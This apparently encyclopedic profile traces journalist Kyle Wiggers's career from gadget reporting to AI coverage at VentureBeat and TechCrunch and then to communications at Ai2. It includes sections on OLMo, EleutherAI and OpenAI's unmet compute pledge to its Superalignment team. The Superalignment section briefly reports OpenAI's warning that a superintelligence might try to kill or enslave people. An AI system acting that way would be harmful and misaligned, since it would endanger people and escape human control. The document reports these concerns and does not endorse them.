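# Kyle Wiggers: a career in technology journalism, from gadget news to AI reporting

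## From gadget news to AI reporting at VentureBeat, to March 2022

Kyle Wiggers is an American technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for two news sites, VentureBeat and then TechCrunch, between 2018 and 2025. Before that he wrote about phones, smartwatches and other consumer gadgets. The evidence for the career is thin. It consists mostly of bylines, the lines that name an article's author, and of three short notices by Chris Roush on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. Roush (2022), in *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*, covered the move between the two sites. Roush (2025), in *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*, reported a promotion, and Roush (2025), in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*, reported the departure. Bylines and notices together give this outline:

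- About summer 2015 to autumn 2017: contributor to Digital Trends, a consumer technology site. These dates are an inference from the events in the stories.
- Dates unknown: writer for four sites about Android phones, and search engine optimization (SEO) editor at Fatherly, a site for parents.
- June 27, 2018, or earlier, to March 2022: AI reporter at VentureBeat, with the title of senior staff writer by the end.
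- March 28, 2022, to June 2025: TechCrunch, first as a senior reporter and from March 2025 as AI editor.
- June 2025: departure for a communications job.

VentureBeat and TechCrunch both report on technology companies, largely for people who work in the industry or invest in it. Matt Marshall launched VentureBeat in September 2006 after covering venture capital for the San Jose Mercury News for five years, according to his VentureBeat staff biography, *Matt Marshall*. In *Leaving TechCrunch* (2025), a longtime TechCrunch reporter summed up that site's subject as "tech and startups."

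A beat is the subject or set of companies that a reporter covers regularly. An AI beat includes the labs that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, as well as the companies that sell products using those models, academic research, and what governments are doing about AI. In 2018 that was still a specialist subject, and Wiggers came to it from gadget news, a much more ordinary kind of technology writing.

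### Gadgets

Wiggers graduated from Ohio University, but Roush doesn't give the year or the degree. Wiggers also wrote for Android Police, Android Authority, Droid-Life and XDA-Developers, which Roush groups as "gadget blogs." Roush doesn't date this work, so it is unclear whether Wiggers did it before, during or after his time at Digital Trends.

As an SEO editor at Fatherly, Wiggers's job was to make the site's articles easier to find through Google and other search engines. SEO editors pick subjects that people are already searching for, put the words they type into headlines, and update old pages so that they keep their place in the results. The Fatherly job could have fallen in the roughly seven months between the last Digital Trends stories and the first known VentureBeat bylines, but no source confirms this.

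Wiggers's early work is better documented from his time at Digital Trends, which keeps an archive of his stories titled *Latest by Kyle Wiggers*. One of the oldest covers T-Mobile's launch of a phone-leasing plan called Jump on Demand, which suggests a date of summer 2015. The archive also lists a review of the Asus ZenWatch 2 and a story on Apple's release of new software for its watch, both from later that year. Several stories from January 2016 cover products from CES, the annual electronics trade show in Las Vegas, including a hands-on report on a cheap Lenovo phone and news of battery packs and a waterproof watch case.

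Most of this was news that any gadget site would have carried, but Digital Trends labeled one story, from about late 2016, an exclusive. The story was about Google's plans for pop-up events in New York to show off Daydream, its virtual reality platform.

The last batch, in Digital Trends' *Kyle Wiggers*, dates from about autumn 2017 and gives the best picture of the job. Of its 34 stories, three compare rival phones, such as Google's Pixel 2 XL and Samsung's Galaxy Note 8, and two review a game controller and an Amazon tablet. Several report offers from phone carriers, such as a Halloween deal from MetroPCS with four unlimited lines for $100. Others are how-to guides, including one on getting the Pixel 2's software features on an older Android phone. There is also a little business news, about a supplier suing the phone start-up Essential over trade secrets.

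AI appears in two of the 34 headlines. One is a question about whether the AI in a Huawei phone could beat the edge-to-edge screen of an LG phone. The other is about a new assistant from Boomerang, a San Francisco email start-up, that used AI to pick out important messages. A few more stories cover voice assistants, such as a Motorola speaker attachment with Amazon's Alexa inside. In all of these stories, AI is a feature of something a reader might buy. None of the 34 covers the research behind AI or the companies doing it.

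### The AI beat at VentureBeat

VentureBeat already had an AI channel when Wiggers arrived. Khari Johnson had joined in 2016 as the first person hired to build it, according to his short biography on the website of TWIML, a machine learning podcast.

The earliest known Wiggers bylines are in a list of stories on VentureBeat's channel for software developers, which the Internet Archive copied on July 8, 2018. Four of them date from June 27. He may well have started earlier, because the list goes back only to June 26 and four stories in a day suggest that he had already settled in.

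Over seven days that list has 15 stories by Wiggers, most of them about AI. Some resembled the product news at Digital Trends, except that the customers were businesses. Google was adding AI-powered recommendations to its office software, and the storage company Box was adding AI services from Microsoft and IBM. Other stories covered research. Google had a computer vision model that could track objects and colorize video, IBM researchers had designed a power-efficient chip for training AI, and a team at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had demonstrated a way to hijack neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most modern AI.

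A third strand was funding stories, which report that a start-up has raised money from investors and are common at sites like VentureBeat. The sums that week ranged from $3.1 million for Guardian Optical Technologies, which made a sensor for car interiors, to $250 million for Automation Anywhere, which sold software to automate office work. VentureBeat marked the Guardian Optical Technologies story as an exclusive.

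Two and a half years later, the mix of stories was similar and the pace was, if anything, higher. A copy of VentureBeat's homepage from January 20, 2021, has 14 stories by Wiggers from the previous six days. Six are about funding, totaling $294 million, and the largest amount is $132 million for K Health, which was launching a telemedicine service for children. Seven of the 14 appeared on January 19, six of them between 4:00 and 6:00 in the morning by the site's clock. That pattern suggests embargoes, under which companies give reporters an announcement early on condition that nobody publishes it before a set time. A reporter with seven stories in a day can't have done much independent digging on each, and most of this output shouldn't be read as investigative work.

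The research stories from that week show some caution about company claims. One headline, "Facebook claims its AI can anticipate COVID-19 outcomes using X-rays," attributes the claim to Facebook. Another story covered a proposal to use Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in a chaotic kitchen, to test how well AI systems cooperate.

### Self-driving cars and OpenAI's robots

Wiggers regularly covered self-driving vehicles. He has the byline on a July 2018 story about a partnership between the Chinese search company Baidu and Intel's Mobileye, and on a January 2021 story about a plan by the self-driving company Aurora and the truck maker Paccar to develop driverless trucks. Two longer VentureBeat stories, one on self-driving cars and one on robotics, are probably also his, but this is inferred from their subject matter rather than from a byline.

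The first, VentureBeat's *Challenges of developing autonomous vehicles during coronavirus COVID-19 pandemic*, is from April 2020. A month earlier, Uber, Cruise, Aurora, Argo AI and Lyft had taken their test cars off the road, and Waymo, the self-driving company that shares a parent with Google, had paused its taxi service in Phoenix. The cars' cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply the data that trains the driving software. The story was about how the companies could keep developing the software with the cars parked.

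Their answer was simulation, which the story explains in some detail. Engineers start with a recording from a real drive and run new software on it. Then they change the scene, perhaps by adding a cyclist or speeding up the oncoming traffic, and watch what the virtual car does. Other road users have to respond to the car's new position, though they never did so in the recording, and the simulator has to generate any view that the original sensors did not capture. Generating those views is hard to get right, which is one reason a simulated mile may be worth less than a real one.

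Waymo said it simulated 20 million miles a day, roughly as many as its cars had ever driven on public roads. Its simulated total had risen from 10 billion miles in July 2019 to 15 billion, an average of about 17 million a day, which is roughly consistent with that claim. Cruise said it started 30,000 simulations daily. Lyft had only about 100,000 real miles to draw on, and its engineers were improvising. One was running the company's server in her bedroom, with four desk fans to cool it.

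Nearly all of this came from the companies, which had a strong incentive to say that the shutdown was not hurting them. The story also includes people who disagreed. Yandex, the Russian technology company, was still driving in Moscow and argued that public roads present situations that simulators cannot. Brian Collie of Boston Consulting Group expected the pandemic to delay commercial driverless cars by at least three years. The most useful remark is from Jonny Dyer, an engineering director at Lyft, who said the point was to simulate "the right miles" rather than a large number of them. If Dyer was right, the mileage totals elsewhere in the story are poor evidence of who was making progress.

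The complete halt was short: by May 13, when VentureBeat published *Some autonomous vehicle companies resume public testing, others express caution* (2020), several companies had resumed testing on public roads, though Cruise, Lyft, Argo AI and Uber would not discuss their timelines. The industry's longer contraction had more to do with money. Uber and Lyft both sold their self-driving units within about a year, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

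The second story, VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, broke news. It appeared on July 16, 2021, judging by the date in the URL that ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, linked to. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba had mentioned on a podcast that the team had been disbanded, and VentureBeat noticed and got a statement from the company. Four days after the story appeared, Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, credited VentureBeat with the first report.

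OpenAI's best-known robot was a five-fingered hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube. The AI model controlling it had the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets a reward when they work. The best version succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time. Zaremba said OpenAI gave up on robotics because it lacked data. Robots produce data slowly, whereas text is plentiful, and a model can learn general patterns from a huge body of text before adapting to a particular task. Zaremba estimated that this approach, known as pretraining, made intelligence about 100 times cheaper to produce.

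Wiggers also suggests that OpenAI was responding to commercial pressure, noting that robotics is expensive, that Rethink Robotics had shut down, and that Boston Dynamics had passed from Google to SoftBank to Hyundai. This is plausible but circumstantial, since the evidence concerns other companies and both Zaremba and OpenAI's spokesperson gave technical reasons. He also misdates Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, placing it "roughly a year ago" when Microsoft had announced it in July 2019.

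The spokesperson said OpenAI had made the decision the previous October because other approaches were bringing faster progress, and gave reinforcement learning with human feedback as an example. In that method, people judge a model's outputs and their judgments guide its training. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

OpenAI later returned to robotics. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, found job listings for a new team that would train models for other companies' robots. The Robot Report called this a return after three years, counting from July 2021, when the shutdown was reported. The break was closer to four years, because OpenAI had made the decision in October 2020.

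### AI Weekly

Wiggers also wrote for *AI Weekly*, VentureBeat's AI newsletter, from his first known week at the site to nearly his last. Colleagues also wrote editions, and VentureBeat's author page for Khari Johnson lists one on algorithms and the regulation of big technology companies. Writers had more room for opinion in the newsletter than in funding stories. Wiggers's edition of June 29, 2018, for example, was headlined "Hearings on AI show Congress has no answers, either."

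The January 15, 2021, edition of VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* was about EleutherAI, a group of volunteers trying to copy GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Such models are trained on large amounts of text to produce and process language. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept the model itself private, so outside researchers could not inspect or adapt it freely. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, said the project began as "something of a joke" on a chat server for machine learning enthusiasts. He had suggested that someone try to replicate GPT-3, and then he, Leo Gao and Sid Black set up their own server to do it. Leahy told VentureBeat that the task was "very, very hard, but not impossible," given enough computer hardware.

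This story was worth covering early. *Year One*, EleutherAI's history of its first year, credits VentureBeat with the first mainstream article about the group, and the timing fits this newsletter. By July 2021 the group had released GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It took about five weeks to train and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest in size, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). A model with 20 billion parameters followed in early 2022, and The Decoder's *GPT-3 alternative* put it close to OpenAI's largest GPT-3 variant on benchmarks. Leahy's basic claim held up, although the volunteers never matched the largest GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

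The edition of February 18, 2022, is also about who gets to do AI research, and it is the fullest statement of opinion from Wiggers's time at VentureBeat. It responds to AI2050, a plan by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to give $125 million to academics over five years. In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2022), Wiggers welcomes the money but argues that it falls far short, because corporations already dominate the field. He cites one paper that found corporate ties, through funding or affiliation, in 79% of AI research by 2018 and 2019, double the share of a decade earlier. Another study found that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had hired 52 tenure-track AI professors between 2004 and 2018.

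Wiggers gives two reasons why it matters who does the research. Companies may work on problems that can be studied only with enormous data centers, so almost nobody else can check the results. They may also suppress findings they dislike. He illustrates the second with Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher who lost her job in a dispute that involved a paper on the risks of large language models, including abusive language, stereotypes and the carbon footprint of training. In the newsletter, Wiggers reports Google's objection that the paper ignored recent research, but he sides with Gebru, whose work he says "simply spotlighted well-understood problems." He also states as fact that Google fired her, though Google said she had resigned.

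The argument is stronger on access than on motive. Schmidt's fund came to $25 million a year for all of academia, while Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI alone, and that comparison doesn't depend on any dispute about Gebru. Wiggers concedes that universities are also unequal, since computing power is concentrated at the elite ones and a dozen institutions produced most of the widely used datasets. This weakens the case a little, because more money for academics could easily end up at the same few institutions.

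AI2050 continued, and in 2024 its third group of 25 fellows shared $12 million, or about $480,000 each on average. They brought the total to 71 researchers at 37 institutions in seven countries, according to Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds the awards. The money now reaches more than a handful of elite universities, but the sums are still tiny compared with what the companies spend.

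Wiggers signed the February newsletter "AI Senior Staff Writer." On March 23, 2022, Roush reported that Wiggers was leaving for TechCrunch, where he would start on March 28.

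## TechCrunch and the move to communications, 2022 to 2025

Wiggers started at TechCrunch as a senior reporter, but Roush's March 13, 2025 notice of Wiggers's promotion to AI editor listed his previous title as senior enterprise reporter. The two titles may describe the same job, or Wiggers may have moved to enterprise in between.

In technology journalism, "enterprise" means companies that sell to other organizations rather than to consumers. An enterprise reporter covers cloud computing, databases, security and office software, including who buys these products, what they cost and whether they work. An AI reporter follows one technology wherever it is used. The two beats overlap a lot, and Wiggers's 2018 VentureBeat stories about AI features in Google's and Box's office software would have suited either. The overlap grew once ChatGPT came out, eight months after he joined TechCrunch, because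 nearly every business software company then started selling something built on a language model.

The promotion changed the kind of work Wiggers did as well as his subject. Reporters find stories, interview people and write, while editors decide which stories to pursue and who should write them, question the evidence in drafts, and usually make the final decision on headlines. Editors at small news sites often keep reporting too, and Roush doesn't say how Wiggers divided his time. Editors get no byline for their work on other people's stories, so his roughly three months in the job are hard to trace.

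### Open models

Wiggers was covering language models well before he had "AI" in his title. Wikipedia's article on the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) cites his TechCrunch story of February 1, 2024, headlined "AI2 open sources text-generating AI models — and the data used to train them." Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen set up in 2014. The models were the first in a family called OLMo, short for Open Language Model.

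The second half of that headline matters more. To make a language model, developers need a body of text, code that adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts that text well, and tests to evaluate the result. A company can keep all of this private and sell access to the finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. It can also publish the parameters, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and adapt the model, but outsiders still don't know what text the developers trained it on.

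Ai2 published the rest as well. Its *OLMo* (2024) describes a release of the training data, the training code, the models and the evaluation code. The institute says researchers can use these to study how a particular part of the training data affects what a model can do, and to try out new ways of pretraining. The data also helps researchers check whether a model that answers a test question correctly worked out the answer or had seen it in training. This is hard to tell from the parameters alone, but with the data they can search for the question.

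Hanna Hajishirzi, a lead researcher on OLMo, told Fast Company that working only with closed models was like being an astronomer studying the Solar System from newspaper pictures. Connor Leahy and the EleutherAI volunteers had started from much the same complaint three years earlier, but Ai2 had a paid research staff to act on it.

In its February newsletter, Ai2 (2024) listed the TechCrunch headline with others about the release. Fast Company suggested in its headline that the model "may reset the definition of 'open AI'," and another headline included a prediction of a "critical shift" in AI development. The headline on Wiggers's story, which an editor may have written, only describes what Ai2 had released, and readers could check it by downloading the files. Ai2's description of OLMo as "state-of-the-art," by contrast, depends on which models OLMo is compared with and on which tests.

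The question of what counts as open came up again in November 2024, when Meta made its Llama models available to the US military. TechCrunch covered the news, though Wiggers's byline on that story is unconfirmed. Meta calls Llama open source, but it publishes the parameters without the training data, so Llama is much less open than OLMo. In *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, published in Fortune, Meyer (2024) argued that the decision was partly about the dispute over open-source AI. Critics of open models worried that rivals of the United States could download them too, and news outlets had reported only days earlier that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version of Llama. Offering the models to American forces let Meta argue that openness also helped the United States.

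### OpenAI's promise to its safety team

Much of the AI news in these years began as company announcements, and those about safety were especially hard to check. In September 2023, for example, OpenAI invited outside experts to join a Red Teaming Network. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix weaknesses before somebody exploits them. OpenAI took applications until December 1 and looked for people with relevant expertise, varied backgrounds and languages, and no conflicts of interest.

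TechCrunch reported on the network, again without a confirmed Wiggers byline. Under the terms, OpenAI chose the members and decided which of them would test each model, so a member could not expect to see every new one. The network gave OpenAI outside help and could find real problems, but it was not an independent inspection.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had made a bigger promise, and in May 2024 TechCrunch reported that the company had not kept it. That report is probably the best-known safety story TechCrunch published during Wiggers's time there, but his authorship of it is also unconfirmed. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, which relayed the story, credits TechCrunch rather than a particular reporter, so it is safer to treat the story as an example of the site's AI coverage than of his own.

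The promise concerned a new team called Superalignment, led by OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. Its job was to work out how people could control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI said such a system might try to kill or enslave people and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute in practice means time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Researchers can do very little experimentation on large models without it.

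TechCrunch's report relied on one anonymous member of the team, who said that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the 20%. A team member would know whether the requests had failed, but might not know why or how much other teams were getting, and might well have been angry with the company. One such source is weak evidence for an accusation like this, but part of it was already public because Leike had just resigned and written on X, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute."

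Fortune had much stronger evidence a few days later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it had never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment's was far below the promised level. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

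It is hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short because, according to one of Kahn's sources, the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge could have meant 20 units a year for four years, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest of the 20 in the fourth. A team that got 4 units in its first year would have received a fifth of what it was due on the first reading, four-fifths on the second, and more than it was due on the third.

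Kahn doesn't give the team's actual allocation, so the reporting doesn't show which of these readings OpenAI failed to meet. The team lasted only ten months, and OpenAI could in theory have delivered most of the compute later. The rejected requests are better evidence than the missing 20% because, whatever the pledge meant, they show that the team wanted more compute at the time and couldn't get it.

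Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both could be true, but the second account is more damaging to OpenAI because it would mean the company was neglecting the pledge before any falling-out with Sutskever.

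In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. But according to one source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their equity, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about that clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing the paperwork. Fortune had more sources than TechCrunch, which makes its account more reliable, but the two accounts may not be fully independent, because TechCrunch's source could have been one of Kahn's.

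After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company described this as a reorganization. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), it said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research and had begun the change "weeks ago." Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the compute while the team still existed.

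Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, the same month. In August, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks) had left. In September OpenAI created a mission alignment team, whose job was instead to promote the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity. OpenAI has since broken up that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

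### Reporting and opinion

The Superalignment story combines facts, sources' claims and opinions, so readers could easily credit a reporter with someone else's views. OpenAI's pledge is on the public record, while the account of the refusals comes from sources who spoke to TechCrunch and Fortune. Leike was giving his own judgment when he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and Kahn went further, asking whether anyone should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. Even if Wiggers wrote the TechCrunch story, reporting a source's complaint would not make it his opinion.

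In his VentureBeat newsletter of February 2022, Wiggers argued in his own name that companies had too much control over AI research. TechCrunch's AI newsletter, *This Week in AI*, would be the natural place to look for similar arguments, but Roush's notices don't mention it, and Wiggers's part in it is too poorly documented to attribute any particular opinion to him.

### Leaving journalism

On June 6, 2025, Roush reported that Wiggers would leave TechCrunch the following week for a communications job, without naming the employer. Yahoo had sold TechCrunch to the investment firm Regent that March, shortly after Wiggers's promotion, but no source connects the sale with his decision to leave.

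The new employer was almost certainly Ai2, the institute behind OLMo. Ai2's *Team directory* includes a Kyle Wiggers, without a job title, and Ai2 also lists him as a member on its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The profile of the Bluesky account kylelwiggers.bsky.social gives his title as "Ai2 Comms Lead." A post quoted there, dated July 31, 2025, and written in Ai2's voice, calls him the institute's "new Comms Lead." None of these pages mentions TechCrunch, so the link to the former AI editor is inferred from the matching name, field and timing.

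Communications staff write an organization's announcements, pitch stories to reporters and arrange interviews with its researchers. Wiggers had dealt with such staff for years as a reporter, and Ai2 had included his story about OLMo in its newsletter. The story appeared sixteen months before he left TechCrunch, and there is no sign that he was discussing a job with Ai2 then. His writing about Ai2 since joining differs from that story because promoting the institute is now part of his job.
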